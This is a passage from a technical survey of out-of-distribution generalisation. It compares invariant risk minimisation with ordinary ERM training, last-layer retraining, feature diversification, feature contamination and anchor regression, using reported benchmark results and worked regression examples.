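| Leave one environment out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

CORAL and MMD are designed to make the distribution of learned features similar across environments. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any model-selection rule. The ColoredMNIST scores are averages over three test environments, so they are not comparable with those in the original IRM paper.

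IRM beats ERM on average only under the oracle rule, and only because of ColoredMNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages about 69.0% under that rule and ERM about 70.7%. Even on ColoredMNIST, IRM does no better than ERM when selection uses only held-out data from the training environments.

Choosing settings by test accuracy favours a method like IRM because one of its settings is the strength of the penalty. On ColoredMNIST, selecting runs by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments favours those that use colour, while selecting them by accuracy on labelled data from the test environment favours those that ignore it. Tuning on the test environment therefore supplies the information that IRM was meant to infer. IRM tuned this way would lead ERM tuned on the training environments by 18 points, but the lead is 12 points when both are tuned by the oracle rule. Kamath and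 colleagues note that, in the original ColoredMNIST experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues selected IRM's settings partly by test accuracy and chose ERM's arbitrarily. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) expanded the comparison to fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models in the version published the next year. Again, no algorithm beat ERM by more than a point, and no improvement was statistically significant. They also noted that most of the algorithms reduce to ERM under some settings, such as a penalty of zero. The near-ties therefore result partly from the algorithms' design, since a hyperparameter search can lower the penalty when it doesn't help. Researchers also dispute whether these datasets contain the kind of shift that IRM addresses.

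### The effect of pretraining

DomainBed scores may reflect ImageNet pretraining more than what a model learns from the training environments. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50 on those environments. One retrains the whole network. The other, linear probing, retrains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

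Linear probing was more accurate than full retraining on Office-Home test data (67.9% against 65.5%) and slightly less accurate on VLCS (76.0% against 77.1%). On PACS it was far worse overall (67.3% against 85.3%), but both methods got about 97% when the test environment consisted of photographs. Linear probing generally did relatively better on images that resembled ImageNet. This pattern disappeared when Yu and colleagues switched to self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels. With one such method, linear probing got 43.4% on Office-Home and full retraining got 57.3%.

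If a network that learns little from the training environments can match one that learns a lot, test accuracy is a poor measure of how well a network found what those environments have in common. The ties between IRM and ERM on such datasets are then weak evidence against IRM, and they do not show that ERM found the invariant features. Yu and colleagues recommend using either self-supervised pretraining or no pretraining, and testing each trained model in several environments. When the same settings had to be used for three test environments of the NICO++ image collection, the advantage of oracle selection fell from 1.26 points to 0.72. The rankings of ten algorithms changed when Yu and colleagues re-evaluated them under the revised rules.

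### Over-invariance

A strong penalty can also remove features that the model should keep. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this over-invariance. Let Z be the invariant features and O a subset of them. O is over-invariant if

E_train[Y | O] = E_train[Y | Z], but E_test[Y | O] ≠ E_test[Y | Z].

For example, if every cow in the training pictures has horns, a model could identify cows by their horns and ignore the rest of their shape. It would do just as well in training but would fail on hornless cows. According to Wang and colleagues, this happens because there are too few training environments to show that the rest of the shape matters, and because the penalty discourages the model from using any feature that might violate invariance.

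In a synthetic test, they gave networks eight invariant features with different amounts of noise and measured how strongly the learned representation responded to each group. The responses were very unequal under both IRMv1 and a related method, VREx. This is weak evidence that the penalty caused the loss, because an ideal classifier would also give unequal weights to features with unequal noise. Their ColoredMNIST results fit the diagnosis better. On grey digits, which provide no colour cue, ERM's accuracy was 70.7% and IRM's was 66.7%, although IRM's varied by 2.3 points between runs.

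DivIL, a proposed remedy, keeps the invariance penalty and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of two altered copies of the same example and pushes apart those of different examples. The model therefore has to keep details that distinguish individual examples. DivIL also sets part of the representation to zero when computing this loss.

On ColoredMNIST, adding DivIL to IRM raised the test accuracy from 65.3% to 66.4%, which is within the variation between runs. Two other invariance methods gained even less. DivIL scored higher than CIGA, the invariance method it was built on, on all eight graph datasets, six of them from drug discovery, but most of those gains were also small compared with the variation. The largest improvement was on artificial graphs with a strong spurious correlation, where accuracy rose from 59.6% to 66.9%. DivIL also did better than IRM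 in a test on text. These results suggest that keeping more detail helps, but they do not isolate over-invariance as the cause, because altering the examples and adding a second loss could help for other reasons.

### Repairs, and where IRM works

Defenders of invariant learning can reply that IRMv1 is a bad implementation of a good idea. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace its failures to the way it compares environments. IRMv1 imposes a separate condition in each environment, and once the classifier is restricted to a scaling factor, these conditions no longer force anything to be equal across environments. Their alternative, MRI, compares the environments directly. Its practical version requires that

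E_e[f(X)·Y] is the same for every training environment e.

In the two-bit example, a linear predictor outputs w₁·(digit) + w₂·(colour). The expected product of its output and the label is 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ in the first environment and 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂ in the second. These are equal only if w₂ is zero, so requiring them to be equal makes the predictor ignore the colour. Huh and Baidya proved that this works for linear models in general if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ enough. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues, they did not assume Gaussian noise or two-valued labels, but they did not reduce the number of environments needed. MRI also assumes that the frequency of each label and the distribution of the invariant features stay constant across environments, which would exclude the pneumonia epidemic.

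Their experiments show that some of IRM's trouble comes from the optimisation. With the usual penalty, IRM often collapsed to a predictor that gave the same output for every image, and it averaged 23% test accuracy on ColoredMNIST. With the augmented Lagrangian method, a more stable way of imposing the same constraint, it got 66%, about the same as MRI's 65%. ERM got 10%, and a network trained on images with uninformative colours got 74%. In a variant where the digit matched the label 90% of the time, MRI and IRM again had similar accuracies (90% and 91%), but MRI's test loss was much lower (0.29 against 0.47).

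MRI did not improve accuracy on real photographs. On two-class versions of the datasets, its accuracy was 71% on VLCS and 36% on Terra Incognita, compared with 75% and 39% for ERM, although MRI had a lower test loss than ERM on VLCS. Huh and Baidya think the environments in these datasets overlap too little for either IRM or MRI to work.

Another reply is to state conditions under which invariance across the training environments extends beyond them. Kamath and colleagues proved that, when inputs and labels have finitely many values, almost any two training environments are enough for the full version of IRM to identify the invariant predictors. The probabilities must vary analytically with whatever distinguishes the environments, which roughly means that their values over a small range determine their values everywhere. Continuity is not enough, because the pattern could change direction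 outside the training range. For the version with a single scaling factor, their proof requires infinitely many training environments.

ColoredMNIST satisfies most of these conditions, with one spurious dimension and two training environments that overlap fully. IRM's advantage over ERM on this dataset is large and repeatable. Wang and colleagues measured test accuracies of 65.3% for IRM and 14.2% for ERM. With real photographs, the spurious dimensions usually cannot be counted, so there is no direct way to check whether there are enough training environments.

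## The argument that ordinary training already learns the useful features

A neural-network classifier usually has two parts. Most of its layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the features φ₁(x) to φₙ(x). A final linear layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, with one such sum for each label:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x).

A network that fails to recognise a cow on a beach may have no feature that responds to the animal's shape, or it may have one but give more weight to the features that respond to sand. IRM normally trains the whole network, which makes sense if the shape feature is missing. If the network has the feature but underweights it, refitting the last layer should be enough. Several groups of researchers think underweighting is the usual problem.

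### Last-layer retraining

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, only 240 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

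They trained ResNet-50 networks, starting from ImageNet weights, on four versions of the data. Then they tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on pictures of the same kinds of birds on a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, landscape backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
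| Background matches the bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Once the landscape was gone, the networks trained on biased data recognised the birds almost as well as the others did, including the network whose training data never showed a bird on the wrong background. The network in the last row, trained only on grey backgrounds, did about as badly on landscapes as the one trained on the standard data. It may have picked up some of the correlation from ImageNet, but the result suggests that an unfamiliar background can harm recognition as much as a misleading one.

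To correct the weights, Kirichenko and colleagues use a method they call deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the biased data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a smaller dataset in which every group has the same number of examples, so that the background does not predict the label.
4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features of this dataset, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

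The table compares DFR with ERM and with Group DRO, which trains the whole network to perform well on its worst group and requires a group label for every training example. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 1% of the training data. MultiNLI and CivilComments are text datasets.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
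|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matches Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets without changing any features. Its average accuracy is lower than ERM's on all four. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so using the spurious correlation raises a model's score.

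Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to measure feature quality. They refitted the last layer on features from ERM and from specialised methods such as Group DRO, and found that ERM's features were highly competitive. Much of the specialised methods' advantage therefore probably comes from better weights in the last layer. The choice of architecture and pretraining had a large effect on feature quality.

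Ordinary training sometimes fails to learn the useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, which determines the label. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, a refitted last layer could identify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0% before refitting. Refitting still worked well if the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck.

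Reweighting also has limits on ImageNet. When an object's shape and texture suggest different classes, a standard ResNet-50 picks the shape's class in 21.4% of the cases where it picks one of the two. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

DFR shows that the features contain the necessary information, but not that anyone could have found the right weights from the biased training data. Whoever assembles the balanced dataset must already know which correlation to break and have examples that break it. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all competing methods use data with group labels to choose their settings, and that training on such data is better than only tuning on them. This is a good defence of DFR against those methods, but it does not help someone who has only the biased distribution.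 Kirichenko and colleagues also found that refitting on the original training data worked much worse than refitting on held-out data. They describe later work by Qiu and others that needs no balanced dataset and instead gives more weight to withheld training examples according to their loss, though this presumably still requires some examples in which the correlation fails. There is a separate dispute about whether Waterbirds resembles the shifts that models meet in practice.

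### Domain-adjusted regression

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion on datasets from DomainBed. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training environments, froze its features, and fitted a new last layer on examples from the training and test environments together. They call this "cheating", although they did not fit the layer on the examples used to measure accuracy. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 percentage points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a network with every layer trained on all the environments, though on a few environments a gap of about 5 points remained.

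ERM training on the dataset added something useful to the pretrained features. When the same cheat was tried with the original pretrained features, without that training, accuracy was not reliably good. This was a check on the possible objection that a large pretrained network has so many features that some linear combination of them will fit anything.

If the features are sufficient, the remaining problem is to find good weights without data from the test environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose domain-adjusted regression (DARE), which corrects for differences between environments instead of discarding the features that differ. Suppose two hospitals measure the same substance in the blood, but one hospital's machine gives readings twice as large as the other's. A given reading then implies a different probability of disease at each hospital, so the reading is not an invariant feature,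 and IRM would have to drop it. Dividing each hospital's readings by their standard deviation makes them comparable, so the model can use the feature.

DARE does this for all features at once. Let x be the vector of frozen features, and let μ_e and C_e be its mean and covariance matrix in environment e. DARE solves the following problem:

minimise Σ_e E_e[ℓ(βᵀC_e^(−1/2)x, y)] over β,

subject to: for every training environment e, the input μ_e gives every label the same predicted probability.

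Multiplying by C_e^(−1/2) gives each feature a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between features. Ideally, the method would also subtract each environment's mean, but the test environment's mean is unknown. The constraint avoids this problem by making the prediction insensitive to the means. The test covariance is also unknown, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use the average of the training adjustments. They can instead estimate the covariance from unlabelled test examples if these are available.

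DARE provably minimises the worst-case error over a restricted set of environments. In these environments, the mean of the features may shift in directions in which it varied during training, up to an overall limit, but shifts in new directions must be small. Earlier guarantees for invariant prediction applied only once the number of environments passed a threshold, whereas DARE's error approaches the optimum gradually as environments are added, if most of the variation lies in a few directions. The theory assumes that, after a separate linear adjustment in each environment, the features relate to the label in the same way everywhere. In the hospital example, this assumption would fail if the readings varied more at one hospital because its patients differed more from one another, and not because of the machine.

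When each method fitted only the last layer, using the same ERM features, DARE's average accuracy was higher than ERM's by 3.2 points on Office-Home, 2.3 on DomainNet and 1.0 on PACS, and 0.2 points lower on VLCS. IRM also beat ERM on three of these four datasets, which suggests that its penalty helps more when it acts on a linear classifier than on a whole network. But all these gains are much smaller than those from fitting the last layer with labelled data from the test environment. Good last-layer weights therefore exist for these features, but no method in this comparison found them without such data.

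### What ERM and IRM learn during training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried to explain how ERM can fail and still learn invariant features. They analysed a two-layer convolutional network trained on inputs with two parts. One part is pure noise. The other is

y·a·v₁ + y·b·v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the directions of the invariant and the spurious feature. The signs a and b are normally +1, but a is −1 with probability α, which is the same in every environment, and b is −1 with probability β_e, which varies. In ColoredMNIST, α is 0.25 and β_e is 0.1 or 0.2.

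They proved that ERM learns both features at once, and that it learns the spurious one faster if that feature is more reliable on average in training. This happens because, early in training, while the network's outputs are still near zero, each feature's coefficient grows in proportion to the feature's correlation with the label. In ColoredMNIST this correlation is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the shape and 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.7 for the colour. The colour coefficient grows faster, but the shape coefficient grows too, so refitting the last layer can recover the shape feature.

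*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) also analyses a two-layer convolutional network, but its result is more pessimistic. The network learns the spurious feature quickly, while the useful feature hardly changes from its random starting value. How much of the useful feature ERM learns therefore depends on the details of the model and the data, as it did in the experiments with cars and trucks.

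IRMv1 learns even less if it starts from a random network. Chen and colleagues proved that, with a strong penalty, neither the invariant nor the spurious feature grows, however many environments there are. A network that always outputs zero has a penalty of zero, because rescaling zero changes nothing, and the penalty holds the network near that point. After enough ERM training, the next step of IRMv1 strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one. But if ERM has barely learned the invariant feature, IRMv1 weakens it further. This explains why researchers usually train with ERM before IRM, and why the length of the ERM phase greatly affects the result.

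### Rich features

If IRM can only select among features that the network already has, a natural response is rich feature learning, which means learning more features before selecting. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) introduced an early method, Bonsai, which repeatedly trains new networks on the examples that earlier ones got wrong and then combines what they learned.

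Chen and colleagues simplified this into feature augmented training (FeAT), which keeps a single network:

1. Train with ERM, then divide the training data into the examples the network gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Train again with a new last layer, minimising the largest loss among the sets that still need new features. At the same time, keep the loss low on the examples that were already right, using the old last layer.
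3. Repeat until the network finds no new predictive features, then average the last layers.

On ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 had a test accuracy of 59.8% with frozen ERM features, 70.3% with Bonsai's and 70.6% with FeAT's. It reached 67.3% when the ERM features could still change during IRMv1 training, which is the more common procedure. Rich features alone were not enough, since applying ERM to FeAT's features gave only 17.3%. The 70.6% came after two rounds of FeAT, and a third round destroyed what the network had learned, reducing accuracy to 10.1%.

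The results on WILDS help separate missing features from bad weights. In Camelyon17, one of its datasets, models must detect tumour tissue in slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary ERM model with some data from the test hospital raised its accuracy from 74.3% to 95.1%. Using FeAT's features instead of ERM's raised it only to 95.3%, so the weights were clearly the problem. On satellite images, refitting with OOD data raised accuracy in the worst region from 33.6% to 42.0%, or to 43.5% with FeAT's features. But last-layer retraining is not a reliable repair for every shift. On the camera-trap dataset iWildCam, it lowered the macro F1 score, which averages performance over species, from 28.2 to 23.2.

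None of this work defined what makes one set of features richer than another. Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, proposed a definition. They call a feature informative if a classifier that uses it alone can reach a training loss of at most δ, where δ is a chosen threshold. Let S(Φ) be the set of distinct informative features in a representation Φ. Then

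Φ₁ is richer than Φ₂ if and only if S(Φ₁) ⊃ S(Φ₂).

Under this definition of richness, ten copies of a colour feature count as one. A network that has learned both shape and colour is richer than one that has learned only colour, but the definition does not rank a network that has learned only shape against one that has learned only colour. Richness is also defined only on the training data, so a spurious feature counts as much as an invariant one, and an invariant feature that predicts the label too weakly in training doesn't count at all. Richness therefore cannot guarantee OOD accuracy, and a method such as IRM or VREx must still select from the features the network has learned.

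Leng and colleagues used the definition to find a weakness in FeAT. If ERM's training loss is low enough, the model misclassifies almost no examples, so FeAT has almost nothing from which to learn new features and reduces to ERM. This happens when the spurious correlation is very strong, which is also when new features are most needed. Their own method, DOREEN, trains two or more networks together, penalises similarity between features both across networks and within each one, and then concatenates the features.

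They fitted a last layer with VREx on the frozen features from each method. The table gives mean test accuracies for three versions of ColoredMNIST, where guessing gets 50%.

| Version of ColoredMNIST | ERM features | FeAT features | DOREEN features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour is the stronger predictor | 66.0% | 70.8% | 69.6% |
| Shape is the stronger predictor | 81.2% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Colour is an extremely strong predictor | 49.0% | 49.7% | 56.7% |

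The last row supports FeAT's diagnosis, though DOREEN is still only about 7 points better than guessing. DOREEN's advantage on real images is modest. When the last layer was refitted with OOD data, accuracy on Camelyon17 was 96.9% with DOREEN's features and 95.1% with ERM's, and worst-region accuracy on the satellite images was 45.1% with DOREEN's and 42.0% with ERM's.

### Training several hypotheses and choosing one

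DOREEN diversifies features and leaves the choice between them to a later stage. Other methods diversify whole classifiers, or hypotheses, and then select one. DivDis and D-BAT, for instance, train several hypotheses that all fit the labelled training data but disagree on unlabelled data from a different distribution. If one hypothesis relies on the background, the disagreement may force another to rely on the animal. Someone then picks the best hypothesis, perhaps using a few labelled test examples, and discards the others. Ensembles also use diverse models, but average their predictions instead of selecting one model.

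Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that selection methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. D-BAT rewards a new hypothesis for disagreeing with the old one on every unlabelled example, while DivDis rewards it for being statistically independent of the old one, which means disagreeing on half the examples when the two labels are equally common.

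Suppose the old hypothesis classifies cows and camels by the background. If every unlabelled picture shows an animal on the wrong background, the correct rule always disagrees with the old hypothesis, and D-BAT favours the correct rule. If only half the pictures do, the correct rule disagrees half the time, so DivDis favours it, while D-BAT pushes the new hypothesis away from the correct rule. In experiments that paired handwritten digits with cars and trucks, accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the unlabelled data moved away from the mixture that suits each method. A user who doesn't know how often the correlation breaks in the unlabelled data cannot tell which method to use.

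The choice of network also mattered. On Office-Home and on a version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation in training, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed the unlabelled data, and the better network depended on which unlabelled set they used. With one set, D-BAT got 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With another, it got 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using the ResNet-18.

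Training more hypotheses did not help D-BAT, whose accuracy on Waterbirds with the second-best network stayed at 57.1% for any number of hypotheses from two to five. Benoit and colleagues proved that, for n test examples with two possible labels, 2n − 1 hypotheses can all differ from one another on at least half the examples without any of them being right on more than half. Diversity must therefore be combined with a network that already tends towards the right kind of rule. Benoit and colleagues' accuracy figures are optimistic, because they assumed that the user always selects the best hypothesis.

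### Feature contamination

The main objection to the view that ERM's features are good enough is that a network's features can stop working when the distribution changes, even if the training data contain no spurious correlation. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first gave networks good features to copy. These features came from pretrained "teacher" models such as CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of captioned images and handles many shifts well. For each teacher, they trained a student with the same architecture, from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's features on ID images. They then fitted one last layer to the teacher's features and another to the student's, using only ID data.

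The students had about the same ID accuracy as their teachers but were much less accurate on OOD data. On the ImageNet-based test sets, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and the teachers, after allowing for ID accuracy. They did even worse on iWildCam and DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this, because any correlation in the teacher's features should hurt both teacher and student. The experiment does not show whether the students' features would have been adequate with a last layer refitted on OOD data, the test Kirichenko and colleagues used.

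Their explanation comes from a model in which every usual excuse for failure is absent. The input is a sum of core features, which determine the label perfectly, and background features, which are independent of the label. The two groups occupy perpendicular directions, so a linear classifier could separate them easily. A two-layer network nevertheless learns both. It uses the ReLU activation, which means that each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Contamination happens as follows:

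1. Each neuron starts with random weights, and training makes it active mainly for one class.
2. When a neuron is active on an example of its own class, gradient descent moves its weights towards that input, background included. On an active example of the other class, it moves them away.
3. Because the neuron is rarely active on the other class, little is subtracted, and the background builds up in its weights.
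4. If the background changes at test time, the neuron's sum changes, and it may fall silent on its own class.

For example, let the shape signal be 0.5 for a cow and −0.5 for a camel, and let the background signal be 0.5 for both. A neuron that gives both signals a weight of 1 outputs 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. If the background signal changes to −0.5, the sums are 0 and −1, so the neuron outputs 0 for both animals. A camel neuron with weights of −1 for shape and 1 for background also outputs 0 for both, so no last layer refitted on these two neurons could distinguish the animals.

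Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their model, the training error becomes negligible while the OOD error does not. They also proved that the effect disappears in a linear network, where every neuron responds to every example and the background contributions cancel. Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes a linear activation, so the effect cannot arise in its setting.

The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Neurons in the student networks responded mainly to a few classes, and they became less selective on OOD images. When Zhang and colleagues added red pixels to a standard image dataset independently of the label, the features of a trained network showed clear traces of the colour. These observations fit the theory, but they do not measure how much of the drop in OOD accuracy comes from contamination. The theory covers only two classes and two-layer networks trained from scratch.

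Restricting each training step to the directions of the core features would in principle prevent contamination, but nobody knows how to find those directions in a real network. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on diverse data helps by making the background features linear, so that they stay in the representation but no longer interfere with the core features. They have only preliminary evidence. If they are right, this would help to explain why refitting the last layer works so well on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

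## Where the accounts predict different results

If every correlation kept its training strength at test, the three positions would largely agree, because the model with the lowest ID error would also have the lowest OOD error. They predict different results when correlations change. Which position then looks right depends on how far the correlations move, whether they fail together, whether the model's inputs include the causes of the label, and whether the goal is good average or worst-case performance. A small regression model illustrates how each of these matters, but its numbers are not evidence about real data.

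### One spurious feature

Let V be a cause of the label Y, and let S be an effect of it:

Y = V + N, S = aY + M,

where V, N and M are independent standard normal variables. The coefficient a is 1 in training but can change at test, so S is a spurious feature and V is an invariant one.

A model that uses only V predicts Y = V and has a squared error of 1 in every environment. ERM with both features learns (V + S)/2, which has an error of 0.5 in training. At test, its mistake on each example is

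Y − (V + S)/2 = ½[(1 − a)V + (2 − a)N − M],

so its expected squared error is

¼[(1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 1] = 1.5 − 1.5a + 0.5a².

As a falls from 1, this stays below 1 until a reaches about 0.38. The correlation can therefore lose more than half its strength before the invariant predictor wins. (The invariant predictor also wins if a rises above 2.62, because the model then overreacts to S.)

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) ran a similar simulation in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. Their label was the sum of a causal term, some noise, and a non-causal term multiplied by s, with s = 1 in training. A linear model with all the features did better than one with only the causal feature when s was 1 at test, but did worse when s was −1. They tested only these two values. If the two groups of features are independent, their equation implies a tie at s = 0.5,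 so the exact crossover depends on the model.

Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, give a more general condition. OOD accuracy reliably shows whether a model has learned causal features if the non-causal correlations reverse at test or become weak enough relative to the noise. Under milder shifts, a model that relies on spurious features can score higher than one that doesn't, even if the causal argument is correct.

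### Many spurious features

Now give the model k spurious features, each with its own coefficient, S_i = a_iY + M_i. All the coefficients are 1 in training, where ERM learns the average of V and the k spurious features. Its test error depends only on A, the average of the coefficients at test:

[k²(1 − A)² + (k + 1 − kA)² + k] / (k + 1)².

As k grows, this approaches 2(1 − A)².

| Average coefficient at test | V alone | V and 1 spurious feature | V and 10 | V and very many |
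|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.50 | 7.03 | 8.00 |

Adding features lowers the crossover only from 0.38 to about 0.29. The extra features average out the noise terms M_i but do not cancel a decline common to all the features. Once the correlations no longer hold, adding features increases the error because the model gives less weight to V.

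The argument for using many spurious features therefore holds only if they fail independently. Suppose each correlation has a 10% chance of reversing in a new environment. If the reversals are independent and there are very many features, about a tenth of them reverse in each environment, so A is about 0.8 and the error is about 0.08. If all the correlations reverse together, the error is 0 in nine environments out of ten and 8 in the tenth, which averages 0.8. A model with V and a single spurious feature also averages 0.8, so the extra features do not reduce the average error, and they raise the worst-case error from 3.5 to 8.

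In the case of joint failure, the choice between average and worst-case performance decides the matter. V alone has the higher average error (1 against 0.8) but a far lower worst-case error (1 against 8). More generally, if A has mean m and variance v across environments, the average error with very many features is

2[(1 − m)² + v].

The value of v is close to zero when the spurious features fail independently and large when they fail together. A strict worst-case criterion would reject these features even when they fail independently, because all of them could in principle reverse at once. The average criterion gives that event almost no weight.

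### Unobserved causes

So far V has been safe to rely on because nothing else that influences Y changed. If an unobserved cause adds a constant d to Y at test, while a stays at 1, V still causes Y but is no longer invariant. The error of V alone becomes 1 + d², and the error of (V + S)/2 becomes 0.5 + d²/4. For d = 2, these are 5 and 1.5. S corrects part of the error because it responds to everything that changes Y, including the hidden cause. With very many such features, the error goes to zero.

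In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden causes of this kind explain why models that use every available feature often do well. In their simulation, a hidden variable influenced both the input and the label, and its average differed between environments. The label rose with the input within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data fitted a falling line, an instance of Simpson's paradox. IRM and two other robust training methods behaved similarly. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden variable improved the predictions. This remedy assumes that the added feature's relation to the hidden variable is stable.

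Reddy and colleagues have weaker evidence that such hidden causes are common in real data. They estimated several kinds of shift in eight tabular datasets using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the features, Y the label and E the environment, then I(Y; E | X) − I(Y; E) must equal I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E). For hospital readmission, their estimates give 1.96 for the first difference and 0.01 for the second, so at least one of the estimates must be far off.

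### Anchor regression

The causal predictor is best against unlimited shifts in the features, and ERM is best when the test distribution matches training. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a method for the cases in between. It needs an anchor, a variable that records a source of differences within the training data, such as the hospital or the date, and that none of the other variables influences. Writing r = Y − Xᵀb for the error of a linear model with weights b, the method solves

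minimise E[(r − E[r | A])²] + γ · E[(E[r | A])²] over b.

Here A is the anchor. When it is a list of environments, E[r | A] is the model's average error in each one. The first term measures how much the errors vary within environments, and the second measures how far each environment's average error is from zero. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ERM. Raising γ reduces the differences between environments but allows more error within them. As γ goes to infinity, the solution approaches that of instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. If the anchor influences the label only through the features, that limit gives the causal coefficients.

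Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the anchor regression objective equals the worst-case squared error over a set of test environments. Each environment shifts the variables by a constant, in the same directions in which the anchor moved them in training. The parameter γ limits the shift, which for a single anchor variable can be up to √γ times the typical shift in training. The shifts can also affect the label or hidden causes if the anchor affected them in training. The proof assumes a linear causal model whose coefficients stay the same between training and test.

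In one of their examples, H is a hidden variable and the anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and both noise terms are standard normal. At test, a constant t replaces A. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but H makes X look more useful than that, so ERM learns a coefficient of 1.67. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. The test errors follow from the equations:

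| Shift t | ERM | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

No other coefficient has a lower worst-case error over shifts of up to √5 (about 2.24). The causal coefficient is better only for shifts larger than about 3.5. In another simulation, where the shift acted on the hidden variable instead of on X, the causal coefficient did worse than ERM at every shift size.

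To choose γ, a user needs to know roughly how large future shifts will be. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend holding out whole environments and picking the γ that minimises a chosen percentile of the error across them, which assumes that future environments will differ in similar ways. They tested the method by predicting hourly bike rentals in Washington from the weather, treating each day as an environment. A γ of about 0.35 minimised the 5th percentile of the daily error, and a γ of about 2 minimised the 90th percentile, making it about 10% lower than ERM's. The 10% figure is somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best γ using the test days themselves.

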